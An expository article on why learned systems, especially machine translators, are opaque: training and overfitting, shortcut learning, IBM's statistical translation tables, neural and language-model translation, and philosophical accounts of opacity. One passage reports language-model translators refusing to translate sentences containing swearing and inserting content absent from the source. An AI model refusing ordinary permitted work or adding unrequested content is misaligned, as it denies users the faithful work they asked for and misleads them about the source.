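# Opacity in statistical translation and other learned systems: the risks of not knowing how a model reaches its output

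## Learned systems and how they are tested

A learned system is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. People choose the program's general form, then run a procedure that adjusts a large number of quantities in it until its outputs match the examples. Machine translators, face recognition, spam filters and chatbots all depend on this method. The builders can print out every number in the finished system and still be unable to put into words the rule by which it decides. Critics argue that such a system can therefore work well for a long time and then fail where nobody expected it to. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how examples are turned into a program and how builders check the result.

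### A written rule and a learned one

Most older software consists of rules that people wrote. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a web shop. When a customer adds an item to the cart, the program adds a row to a table containing the customer and product IDs. The programmers work through the possible events in advance, including unusual ones such as a purchase with an empty cart, and can launch the shop before it has any customers. If written rules work every time, the textbook advises against using machine learning.

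Photographs are harder. Suppose a program has to sort holiday pictures into two piles, cows and boats. A computer stores a photograph as a grid of points, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A programmer might write a simple rule that counts the green points and the blue points, then answers "cow" if there are more green points and "boat" otherwise.

That is a bad rule, although it would probably do quite well on most people's pictures. But anyone who reads it can see why it is bad and can, without running it, name pictures it will get wrong, such as a cow on a beach or a barge on a canal between green banks.

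A better rule would have to mention legs, horns and hulls, and nobody knows how to define a leg in terms of pixels. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives a similar example, the "wake word" that switches on a voice assistant. The microphone delivers roughly 44,000 measurements a second, and according to the textbook, its own authors could not write a rule that turns them into a yes or a no. Yet anyone in the room can hear whether somebody said the word. So people supply the answers for a set of examples, and a procedure searches for a rule that fits them.

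The answer that goes with an example is its *label*, and producing labels takes work. For ImageNet, a very large collection of pictures used to train and compare image classifiers, the creators searched the web for pictures matching a noun, then paid people to confirm that each picture showed the thing named. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part, according to *Datasets*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning. The label "cow" doesn't indicate which part of the picture makes it the right answer, and the learning procedure gets no other guidance on this.

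### Training

A *parameter* is a number that is adjusted during training. *Dive into Deep Learning* compares parameters to knobs that change how the program behaves when turned. Once the parameters are fixed, the program is called a *model*. The cow-and-boat job can show how this adjustment works with only two parameters.

Let g be the share of green points in a picture and b the share of blue. The program computes a weighted sum,

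s = w₁g + w₂b

and converts it to a probability that the picture shows a cow, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is above one half when s is positive and below it when s is negative. The weights w₁ and w₂ are the parameters. Both start at zero, so at first the program gives every picture a probability of 0.5.

The first example is a cow in a field, with g = 0.6 and b = 0.2. The label is 1 and the output was 0.5, so the error is 0.5. A standard training procedure multiplies the error by each input and by a step size (here 1), then adds the result to that input's weight. This makes w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. The second example is a boat, with g = 0.1, b = 0.7 and the label 0. The output is about 0.52, which is too high, and the same correction changes the weights to roughly 0.25 and −0.27. If the program now processes both pictures again, it gives the cow 0.52 and the boat 0.46. After two examples, the cow's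 output is slightly higher than the boat's, as it should be. Training repeats this step many times over the whole collection, with each correction meant to reduce the error slightly.

However, green counts as evidence for "cow" and blue as evidence for "boat", and the two weights are nearly equal in size. The procedure has arrived at almost the same bad rule as the programmer, but this time nobody wrote it down. With only two parameters, a person can still identify the rule from the weights.

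A neural network is the same thing on a larger scale. The first layer computes many weighted sums of the raw colour values, then passes each sum through a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative results with zero. The second layer computes weighted sums of those results, and so on up to a last layer with one score per class. Without the non-linear step, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. To train the network, builders need to know how a small change in each weight would alter the error at the end. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates this, and *Deep learning* (2015), a review article in *Nature*, credits methods of this kind with dramatic improvements in the recognition of speech and of objects in images.

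One fairly small image network has 1,649,402 parameters. Its builders could list them all, but the network is still opaque in the roughest sense, because most of the weights apply to sums of other sums and no single weight stands for anything as plain as "green".

### Why some examples stay out of training

If a trained program sorts all of its training pictures correctly, it may have found a good rule, or it may have just stored each picture with its answer, in which case it will be useless on a new picture. This kind of failure, in which a program is right on its training examples but wrong on fresh examples of the same sort, is called *overfitting*.

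Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this danger in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced all the training labels with random ones, so a frog might be labeled "truck". No rule connected the labels to the pictures, so a network could only memorize which label went with each picture. One network, with 1,649,402 parameters, scored 100% on the training pictures and 9.78% on new ones, which is about what guessing gives with ten classes. With the true labels and the same settings, it again scored 100% on the training pictures, but 85.75% on the new ones.

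So the training score was the same for a network that had learned something useful about frogs and trucks and for one that had learned nothing useful about them. In *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, a guide for researchers, Lones (2021) calls performance on the training set "almost meaningless", and this evidence largely supports that description.

Networks can memorise their training examples because they have so many parameters. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n examples that consist of d numbers each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 numbers each, so 103,072 parameters would be enough. The network in the experiment had a different design, but it had sixteen times as many parameters. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) describes the puzzle that networks with far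 more parameters than examples could memorise everything, yet often do well on new cases.

In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained sets of twenty networks on CIFAR-10. The networks in each set differed only in their random starting weights. When trained on the true labels, they gave similar answers to one another on new pictures. When trained on the same random labels, they gave almost the same answers on the training pictures, but on new pictures each network gave different answers with high confidence, and accuracy stayed near chance. The experiment used one modest design and one set of pictures, but it suggests that true labels lead separately trained networks to learn something in common, while random labels leave their behaviour on new pictures dependent on the starting weights. What the networks learn in common may not be what the builders intended,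 since all twenty could have learned to recognise grass, for example, rather than the animal standing on it.

The standard safeguard is the *held-out test*. Before training, the builders set part of the collection aside, and afterwards they score the system on that part only. The usual version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. Duda and Hart complained in their 1973 textbook, quoted in *Datasets*, that early experimenters often used the same data to design a classifier and to test it. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes the split between training and test data as the "one simple trick" on which the field depends. It traces shared test sets back to the late 1950s and says they became popular in the late 1980s. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls such benchmarks the dominant way of evaluating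 models.

A held-out test catches memorising, but using its score to predict later performance assumes that future cases will come from the same source as the collected ones, in the same proportions. Statisticians say that the two sets follow the same *distribution*. Builders usually split the collection at random, which gives the training and test sets the same distribution but cannot make future cases resemble them. In the original data for MNIST, from a US government standards agency, the training digits came from two thousand Census Bureau employees and the test digits from five hundred high school students. The makers of MNIST mixed the two groups and then split the mixture. This made the test set resemble the training set, as a fair score requires, but the score no longer measured how well a system trained on the employees' digits would read the students'.

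### The rule people wanted and the rule they got

A father wants his young daughter to tell salt from sugar by tasting a grain. Tasting is the *intended rule*, the way of deciding that the teacher, or the builder of a system, wants. The girl notices that the salt is always in the blue jar and starts going by the jar instead, which is her *learned rule*. This always works at home. The colour of the jar is a *spurious cue*, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the examples so far but may not later. At her grandmother's house, the blue jar holds sugar. The change from one kitchen to the other is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions in which the examples arose and those in which someone uses the rule.

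*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of this. The researchers trained a small three-layer network to tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers put the shapes in other places. It had learned to rely on position and made no effective use of shape, which most people would take to be the point of the task.

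At least three rules would have earned a good score on the held-out pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white points, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over the other two. The researchers preferred shape, but they could convey that preference to the network only through the examples. The network's design also affects which rule it can learn. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in a picture, could not have gone by position. The designers of this toy experiment planted the cue on purpose, but cues also get into ordinary collections unintentionally. Cows mostly stand on grass, for example, and the same article reports that image networks have failed to recognise a cow on a beach.

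Distribution shift can also be subtle. *Datasets* describes how Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar gathered new test pictures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model they tried scored lower on the new pictures, and the loss was equal to about five years of progress in the field. The models that did better on the old pictures also did better on the new ones, so the old scores had some value as a ranking, but they were too high as predictions of accuracy.

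A reader of the programmer's rule about green and blue points could list its failures in advance. A network with a million and a half parameters may follow a better rule or the same one, and its held-out score can look good either way. The worry is that without knowing the learned rule, nobody can tell where it will stop working.

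## How statistical translation works and what its makers can read in it

For several decades, most machine translation used written rules. *The Rise of Computer-Aided Explanation* (Nielsen, 2015) describes the usual design. The program finds the verb in a French sentence, the nouns that go with it and the adjectives that modify those nouns. It then converts this structure into an English one and looks up each word in a dictionary. If an adjective comes out on the wrong side of its noun, a programmer can find the faulty rule and fix it.

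Writing the rules takes a lot of work, though, because linguists have to define the vocabularies and grammars. Most leading commercial systems still used rules when *Statistical machine translation live* (Och, 2006) introduced Google's statistical alternative.

In the late 1980s, a team at IBM abandoned grammar rules and instead estimated everything from existing translations, an approach called *statistical translation*. Canadian law requires parliament's proceedings to exist in both English and French, and the team obtained about 100 million words of the English text and the corresponding French. A program matched the sentences by length and produced about three million pairs, of which roughly 99% were translations of each other.

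### Two probabilities

*A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) treats every English sentence as a possible translation of every French one and gives each pair a probability. A pair that matches "President Lincoln was a good lawyer" with a French sentence about brushing one's teeth in the morning should get a very low probability.

To translate a French sentence T, the program supposes that somebody produced it by translating an English sentence S, and it looks for the most probable S. By Bayes' theorem,

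Pr(S | T) = Pr(S) × Pr(T | S) / Pr(T)

The French sentence is fixed, so Pr(T) is the same for every candidate and the program can leave it out. The program chooses the S with the largest Pr(S) × Pr(T | S).

The first factor, Pr(S), is the *language model*, which measures how likely the candidate is as English, regardless of the French sentence. The IBM system used a bigram model, in which the probability of each word depends only on the word before it, so the builders could estimate these probabilities by counting pairs of adjacent words in English text.

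To see how much such a crude model can do, the team took 38 sentences of at most ten words, jumbled the words in each, and had a slightly richer model, which takes account of the two preceding words, pick the most probable order. It recovered 24 sentences exactly and another 8 with their meaning intact. One of the failures was "In our organization research has two missions", which the model rearranged as "In our missions research organization has two."

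The second factor, Pr(T | S), is the *translation model*. It measures how likely a translator would be to write the French sentence given the English one. Its simplest version uses only which words occur, so for the French "la maison" it gives "the house" and "house the" the same score. The language model scores "the house" higher because "house the" is rare in English. "The flower" is also good English, but the translation model gives it a low score because "flower" is unlikely to be translated as "maison".

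Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1993) explain in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* why they didn't estimate Pr(S | T) directly, though that may seem simpler. Their translation models wasted most of their probability on strings of words that aren't proper French. This does little harm when the input is a real French sentence, but a model that crude would be hopeless at producing English. With a separate language model to keep the English well formed, the translation model could be useful despite this flaw.

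The program can't score every English sentence, so it keeps a list of promising partial translations and extends the best ones. If it outputs a bad sentence, its builders can diagnose the mistake by computing the product for that sentence and for the correct one. If the bad sentence has the higher product, the probabilities are wrong. If the correct one does, the search failed to find it, though fixing the search might only turn up another bad sentence with an even higher product.

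### Getting word probabilities from whole sentences

The translation model needs a table that lists, for each English word, the probability of each French word. The builders could have calculated these probabilities by counting if someone had marked which words correspond in every sentence pair, but nobody had. The IBM team instead used expectation-maximisation, which starts from a guess about the probabilities, uses it to weight the possible links between words in each sentence pair, recalculates the probabilities from those weights, and repeats.

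Two sentence pairs, "the house / la maison" and "the flower / la fleur", are enough to show the method working. The example uses the simplest of the five models in the 1993 paper, which ignores word order. It leaves out the "empty word" that the full version of that model includes for French words with no English counterpart.

At the start, each of the three French words is an equally probable translation of each English word, so every entry is 1/3. In the first pair, "la" is equally likely to come from "the" or "house", so each gets half a count. The same goes for "maison" and for both French words in the second pair. "The" now has half a count of "la" from each pair, which makes one, plus half a count of "maison" and half of "fleur". Dividing by the total of two gives "la" 0.5 and the others 0.25 each. "House" has half a count of "la" and half of "maison", so both get 0.5.

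In the second round, the count for "la" is still split evenly between the two English words in each pair. But "maison" now has a probability of 0.25 under "the" and 0.5 under "house", so "house" gets two thirds of its count and "the" gets one third. The counts for "the" add up to 5/3 (1 for "la" and 1/3 each for "maison" and "fleur"), so the new probability of "la" under "the" is 1 ÷ (5/3), or 0.6. The counts for "house" add up to 7/6 (2/3 for "maison" and 1/2 for "la"), so the new probability of "maison" under "house" is 4/7, or about 0.57.

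| | "la" given "the" | "maison" given "the" | "maison" given "house" | "la" given "house" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After round 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After round 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

A third round gives 0.69 for "la" given "the" and 0.64 for "maison" given "house", and further rounds move both towards 1. The program has no categories for articles or nouns. It gets the right answer because "the" and "la" appear together in both pairs while the other words change. If the only pair in the collection had been "the house / la maison", no number of rounds would have shown which French word matched which English word.

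The real calculation in 1993 used 1,778,620 sentence pairs. With 58,016 French words and about 42,000 English ones, the table had 2.4 billion possible entries, each starting at a probability of 1/58,016. Only about 25 million of those word pairs appeared together in a sentence pair. After twelve rounds, about 1.66 million entries remained above the cut-off, an average of 39 French words for each English word. The more elaborate models also estimate where words go and each English word's *fertility*, the number of French words it produces.

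Anyone who knows some French can check individual entries. "Should" translates to "devrait" with a probability of 0.330, to "devraient" with 0.123, and to several other forms of the same verb. "Farmers" is split almost evenly between "agriculteurs" (0.442) and "les" (0.418), which makes sense because French often puts an article where English has none. Brown and colleagues warned readers not to take the exact figures too seriously, because they depend on the training sentences and are "not constants of nature".

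### "Hear" and "bravo"

One entry in the 1990 paper gives "bravo" as the most probable French translation of "hear", rather than "entendre", the usual verb for hearing. This is because English-speaking members of parliament show approval by shouting "Hear, hear!" and French-speaking members by shouting "Bravo!" The program also learned to handle the repetition, by letting one "hear" produce "bravo" and the other produce nothing.

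The paper gave the probability of "bravo" as 0.992 and attributed it to the larger of two experiments. A year later, *Erratum to: A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1991) corrected this. The figure had come from the experiment with the smaller vocabulary, and the probability in the other experiment was 0.808.

| | Larger vocabulary | Smaller vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
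| English and French words | 9,000 and 9,000 | 1,000 and 1,700 |
| Training pairs | 40,000 | 117,000 |
| Longest sentence | 25 words | 10 words |
| Sentences with other words in them | Kept, with a marker for each unknown word | Left out |
| "bravo" given "hear" | 0.808 | 0.992 |
| "entendre" given "hear" | 0.079 | 0.005 |

"Hear, hear! / Bravo!" is extremely common in the records, and it always passed the filter because it is very short and all its words are in the small vocabulary. A sentence about hearing from one's constituents would usually be dropped because it contained a less common word or ran past ten words. If a collection has 80 cheers and 20 ordinary uses of "hear", and a filter removes 19 of the ordinary ones, the share of cheers rises from 80% to about 99%. The builders restricted the sentences to keep the task manageable, but this also changed what the system learned about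 "hear", a word they probably weren't thinking of.

"Bravo" is a good translation of "hear" in a parliamentary cheer, but the table can cause errors when used on other text, such as letters from a hearing clinic. There, a French sentence containing "entendre" should often be translated with "hear". The smaller experiment gives "hear" a probability of only 0.005 of producing "entendre", about a sixteenth of the figure in the larger experiment, so the system may choose another English word.

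A held-out test on more parliamentary text is unlikely to show this. The team tried the small-vocabulary system on 73 new French sentences from elsewhere in the same records and judged 48% of the translations reasonable.

The readable table helped here, because someone could look up "hear", see the strange entry, work out where it came from and predict where it would cause errors. In their correction, the IBM team thanked Ken Church for pointing out that 0.992 didn't fit how often "hear" becomes "bravo" in other data from the same source. But a table doesn't show how its numbers were produced. In 1993, the team compared their new probability for "le" given "the", 0.497, with the 0.610 they had printed in 1990. They still attributed the old number to the 9,000-word experiment, although their correction had given 0.443 for that experiment.

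And somebody has to think of looking up "hear" in the first place. Nobody reads through 1.66 million entries.

### Phrase tables

Single words are often too small a unit for translation. The 1990 system produced "aller" from "go" and nothing from "to", although "aller" translates the whole phrase "to go". Brown and colleagues give the example of "high and dry". In French, a boat left high and dry is "échoué" and a person is "en plan", while the literal translation, "haut et sec", is wrong for both. But storing every possible sequence was not feasible, since their English vocabulary allowed more than 1.7 billion two-word combinations and 74 trillion three-word ones.

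Later systems got around this by first aligning the words in their training sentences, then keeping only the sequences that occurred as translations of each other. These sequences are stored in a *phrase table*, where a "phrase" is any run of words, even if it isn't a grammatical phrase. Each row contains a short sequence in one language, a sequence in the other, and a few scores that reflect how often they went together. To translate a sentence, the program cuts it into sequences from the table, tries different translations and orders, and adds up the scores, including one from a language model.

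A developer can list the rows that produced a bad translation and search the training text for the sentences behind each row. Predicting the output is harder, because the combination of rows the system chooses depends on several scores at once and the table is too long to read. People can therefore trace errors in these older systems after they happen, and to some extent look for them in advance, but no one knows the whole rule that produces the translations.

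Google put a statistical system for Arabic and English online in 2006. Och describes training it on billions of words, including both text in the target language alone and human translations. The system had done very well in research evaluations. He told users that it worked better for news than for novels and that they should probably not try poetry. In 2015, Nielsen wrote that the best translation systems, including Google's, still used ideas like IBM's. But he took seriously Noam Chomsky's objection that such models don't explain anything about language.

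### Neural translation

That description was soon out of date, because *neural translation* replaces the tables with a single network trained on the same kind of sentence pairs. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) lists Google, the translation company Systran and the World Intellectual Property Organization among the early adopters.

The program first splits the input into words or parts of words and turns each piece into a list of numbers. Further layers combine these lists, so that the numbers for each piece depend on the rest of the sentence. The output half of the network then writes the translation one piece at a time. At each step, a mechanism called *attention* assigns a weight to every input piece and mixes their numbers in proportion to the weights. From this mixture and the pieces already written, the network computes a probability for every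 piece in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in Koehn and Knowles's systems). Training adjusts all the parameters together to make the human translator's choice more probable.

There is no entry for "hear" in such a network. A developer can still see the probability of each possible next word and print the attention weights, which look a lot like the old word alignments. Koehn and Knowles compared the two by counting how often the input word with the most attention was the one that a standard alignment program picked. They matched 77.2% of the time for English to German but only 14.9% for German to English, where the attention in the plotted example was off by one position throughout the sentence. The translations were good despite this mismatch, and the researchers knew of no intuitive explanation for it.

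A wider search for the most probable translation usually improves the output of statistical systems, but in the neural systems, widening the search beyond a certain point nearly always made the output worse, mainly because it became too short. Koehn and Knowles say that the reason a network picks one word over another is "buried in large matrices of real-numbered values".

### Fluent and unrelated

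To compare the two kinds of system, Koehn and Knowles used the BLEU score, which measures how much a program's output overlaps with a human translation of the same text:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the human version, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four-word sequences. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in the human version. B is 1 unless the output is shorter than the human version, which lowers it. People usually multiply the result by 100.

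BLEU takes no account of meaning. Suppose the human translation is "the members will vote tomorrow morning". The output "the members will vote on Friday" scores 51, although it may have the wrong day. "The members are going to vote tomorrow morning" is correct but scores 0, because it shares no four-word sequence with the human translation. Researchers calculate BLEU over a whole test set, which evens out some of these errors, but small differences in BLEU are still weak evidence of a difference in quality.

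Koehn and Knowles trained a neural and a phrase-based German-English system on each of five collections of text, covering law, medicine, computing, the Koran and film subtitles. They then tested every system on all five. The two medical systems were fairly close on medical text, where the neural one scored 39.4 and the phrase-based one 43.5. On legal text, the same two systems scored 3.9 and 10.2. When the training and test text came from different fields, the neural system scored lower than the phrase-based one in 17 of 20 combinations.

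Both medical systems were useless for law, so the gap of six points is perhaps less important than the way they failed. One test sentence from the subtitles was "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you"). The neural system trained on computing text gave "Switches to paused." The one trained on the Koran gave "Take heed of your own souls." The medical one gave what looks like the title of a work programme for 2002. The phrase-based medical system gave "Schaue by dich around", which is no better as a translation, but a reader can see at once that it is wrong.

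The phrase-based system leaves "Schaue" in the output because its phrase table has no entry for the word. A neural network computes a probability for every possible next word, however unfamiliar the input, and its training has made it good at continuing English text, so it can produce fluent English even when it translates badly. There are exceptions on both sides. The phrase-based Koran system also produced a fluent but wrong English sentence, "And you see", and the neural system for law produced "Sughum gravecorn."

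A single unfamiliar word can have the same effect. One German sentence used the verb "einkesselte" to say that police closed in on a man. The phrase-based system produced "police einkesselte him", and the neural system produced "police stabbed him". Someone who reads only English would look up the untranslated word but believe the mistranslation.

Koehn and Knowles also varied the amount of training data. A neural system trained on 1/1024 of their English-Spanish collection turned a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into a grammatical Spanish phrase about a coordinating body and self-determination. It scored 1.6, while the phrase-based system scored 16.4. When trained on the whole collection of 386 million words, the neural system scored higher, 31.1 to 28.4. Systems of both kinds also got "Look around you" right when trained on all five German-English collections.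 The experiment is nine years old and its systems were small, so it is weak evidence of how often today's translators fail. More varied training data clearly helped, though nobody can be sure that a collection covers everything users will type in.

### Language models as translators

Google's translation products handle around a trillion words a month, according to *New AI-powered live translation and language learning tools in Google Translate* (Sheets, 2025). In December 2025, Google began using its Gemini language models for text in Google Translate, at first in the United States and India and between English and nearly 20 other languages. The change has been gradual. *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】* (石井, 2026), on the Japanese site Jetstream, reported in September that Android users in Japan could choose between an "advanced" Gemini model and a "classic" one. In June, Google released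 a separate model for speech, which covers more than 70 languages according to Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*. OpenAI also has a translation service, ChatGPT Translate.

Language models also do well in comparisons of translation systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) ranks the entries in an annual contest. For English to Chinese, a system with only 7 billion parameters came first, Gemini 2.5 Pro third and GPT-4.1 fifth. The ranking relied on automatic scores, most of them from learned systems, including GPT-4.1, which was also being ranked.

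*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) explains that such scores have largely replaced BLEU because they can compare more than surface wording. Developers build them by further training a language model on human ratings of translations. These scores can handle the sentence about voting tomorrow morning, but the reasons behind them are as hard to read as those behind the translation system's output, whereas anyone can recalculate a BLEU score by hand and see where it came from.

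A language model learns to continue many kinds of text by training on a huge amount of it, and it translates by continuing a request for a translation. According to Shrivastava's *Google's TranslateGemma open AI models can translate text, images*, Google has published some of its translation models, called TranslateGemma, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Anyone can download the parameters, but they don't include a word list to look things up in. The Translate app has offered users more context and explanation since February 2026, according to Slator's *Google Updates Translate with AI-Powered Context and Interactive Features*. This may well help someone choose between two phrasings, but an explanation written by a language model is more output and doesn't show which of the model's parameters led to the translation.

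The errors have also changed. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, studied output from language models at Language Weaver, a commercial translation business. Older neural systems often repeated a word over and over. Language models can do that too, but they also refuse to translate a sentence with swearing in it, or add a remark about how to write a fraction in Japanese. These failures are easy enough to notice, but the smaller ones are more worrying. An English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" came out in Dutch as *North Korea's* programme, a fluent and plausible addition that isn't in the source.

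Vasileva and Sim tried to detect such additions automatically in 197 English-Italian segments, where translators' comments had identified 22. A learned quality model that they had trained further for this task found 18% of them. A second method used word alignment instead, flagging any two neighbouring output words without a counterpart in the source. It found 77%, but only 22% of its flags were correct. In one of the five additions it missed, the Italian called a sea view "breathtaking" when the English had not.

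Some extra words are ones a good translator would add. A recent model expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales" for Italian readers, and turned "Al's was around the corner" into a sentence about Al's *shop*. An alignment program can't distinguish these additions from the North Korea example. The 22 cases don't give an error rate for current services, because the sample was small and selected and the translations came from 2023 models.

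Estimates of how common hallucination is depend heavily on the test and the definition. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues reserve the term for translations with content completely unrelated to the input. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026), a study of what sets off translation inside a language model, also counts refusals and answers in the wrong language. In *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a new test of translation from English into eleven languages because the existing tests didn't expose the failures. Many models had hallucination rates near zero on those older tests, according to Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation*, so a rate near zero might only mean that the test is too easy.

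Detectors that compare a translation with its source can do quite well at catching invented content. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) describes one for Sinhala-English translation and usefully checks whether it really uses the source. The detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of faithful translations paired with their own source sentences, and it flagged all of them when they were paired with the source sentences of other translations. But its main test used errors that the researchers had introduced deliberately, and the detector is itself a learned system.

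*Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a search for a pattern in the English sentences that led to invented translations, which could help predict failures. Of the 2,178 sentences that caused inventions in Chinese, only between 5 and 19 also did so in any one of the other target languages. There may be a pattern within each language pair that the researchers didn't find, but the cause doesn't seem to be something a person could spot by reading the English.

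## What it means for a model to be opaque

People call a system opaque when they can't tell how it gets from its input to its output. The word can describe the system itself or, as Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, the situation of the people who deal with it. The second usage handles difficult cases better.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by subtracting twice their debts from their yearly income, and keeps the formula secret. An applicant can't tell why her score is low. The clerk who applies the formula could easily tell her if the bank let him. But if a predecessor decided to count debts double and left no notes, the clerk can explain how every score was calculated and still not know why debts count double.

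A system is opaque to a person, with respect to some question about how it works, if that person can't answer the question in a reasonable time. Someone who calls a model opaque should therefore be ready to say who can't answer which question.

A model can be opaque even when it has been published. Anyone with a suitable computer can look up any of the 27 billion parameters in Google's largest TranslateGemma model, or run the model to see how it translates a given sentence. But if the model picks an odd English word, nobody, including the people who built it, can find the reason just by reading the parameters. They are a list of numbers that would take more than 850 years to read aloud at one per second without stopping.

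A long computer proof is opaque in a more limited way. In 1976, as Nielsen recounts, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They listed arrangements of regions and showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour, if one existed, would have to contain at least one of them. Then they showed that none of the arrangements could occur in such a map. According to *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021), there were more than 1,000 arrangements, too many for a person to check by hand in a reasonable time.

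A mathematician can say what every step of this proof is for, but can't personally check every step. That isn't enough for some, such as the Fields medalist Pierre Deligne, whom Nielsen quotes as saying he believes in a proof "if I understand it, if it's clear." Still, the proof is much less opaque than the translation model, because nobody assigned a purpose to any particular parameter in the model.

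### Knowing the steps and understanding the result

Philosophers of science had already met this problem in computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which are roughly the steps that matter for justifying the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to ever know them all. The loan formula is opaque to the applicant only until somebody tells her what it is. The 27 billion parameters are essentially opaque to human beings, though perhaps not to a being with a much longer life and a better memory.

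Beisbart objects that it isn't clear which steps are relevant. A climate simulation can be divided into large steps, such as working out the state of the atmosphere at a certain date. These are few enough that a scientist can know the result of each, so on this division the simulation isn't opaque. It can also be divided into single additions. Nobody could know all of them, but it's doubtful that every addition matters.

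He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. One of his examples is a British climate model's prediction that the average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. The scientists know the starting conditions and the equations, and they can test whether the program solves the equations properly. In that sense they know why the answer is 0.44. But to understand it, they would also need to be able to work out how the figure would change if, say, the model treated clouds differently, which is extremely difficult.

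This "what if" question is also the important one for learned systems, where it is even harder to answer. The climate scientists wrote their equations and know which ones describe clouds, but the builders of a neural network have no such equations to start from.

### Where the opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's article *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, as when the bank doesn't publish its code. The second is lack of skill, since published code doesn't help an applicant who can't read it. The third is scale, which creates a mismatch between mathematics in a huge number of dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning" (quoted in Creel, *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*). A law could force the bank to publish its code, and the applicant could hire a programmer, but neither would do much about scale.

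Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill and asks what an expert with full access might still not know. She describes three possibilities.

*Functional* opacity means not knowing the general rule that a program follows. In genetic programming, for example, a computer tries a large pool of programs on a task, then repeatedly swaps and alters pieces of the best ones. The resulting program may work well without anybody knowing its method. Programs that people write can also become opaque in this way. Climate models combine submodels of clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation, and programmers often get these to work together with "kludges", patches that have no theoretical justification. After enough kludges, the model may no longer follow its original, tidy method.

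With *structural* opacity, a person may know the rule but not how the code carries it out. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, calculated the same function with two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that other cosmologists hadn't noticed.

*Run* opacity concerns what happened on one occasion, on one machine, with one set of data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the equipment of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the measurements. Understanding the algorithm and every line of the code would not reveal this error, because neither is at fault.

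The builders of a small neural network can understand its structure fairly well. They know how its layers fit together and can trace how every unit responds to a picture. But Creel points out that they still can't say how much each unit contributed to the result, or why another network classifies differently. They know the algorithm that trained the network but not the rule the network learned, so the remaining opacity is mostly functional.

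Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, divides opacity differently. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts can't say, by inspecting it, why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is *training-opaque* if they can't say how the training data led to its parameters. He compares these to two ways a doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis. The doctor could point to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or say that the symptoms match those of past patients who had cancer.

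The two-weight program for sorting cows from boats has a rule that is easy to read from its weights, but nobody could tell from those weights which picture it processed first. After one cow and then one boat, the weights were about 0.25 for green and −0.27 for blue. Had the boat come first, they would have been about 0.26 and −0.25. The difference is harmless here, but a large network processes its examples in a random order, often several times over. Søgaard notes that two identical copies trained on the same data in different orders will be influenced by different examples. Without a record of the training, nobody can recover what happened.

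Søgaard attributes inference-opacity to size. He takes a model that everybody finds readable, adds one suspect property of neural networks, and asks whether the model becomes unreadable. Size has this effect. If a program judges a short film review by four positive words and two negative ones, a person can say that the four outweighed the two. If thousands of words all count a little, the explanation has the same form, but nobody can hold it in mind. Non-linear steps don't make a model unreadable. Given the rule "if x is above 30, triple it and add 4; if the result is above 15, quadruple it and add 3", anyone with a little patience can work out that 10 stays 10, 20 becomes 83 and 40 becomes 499.

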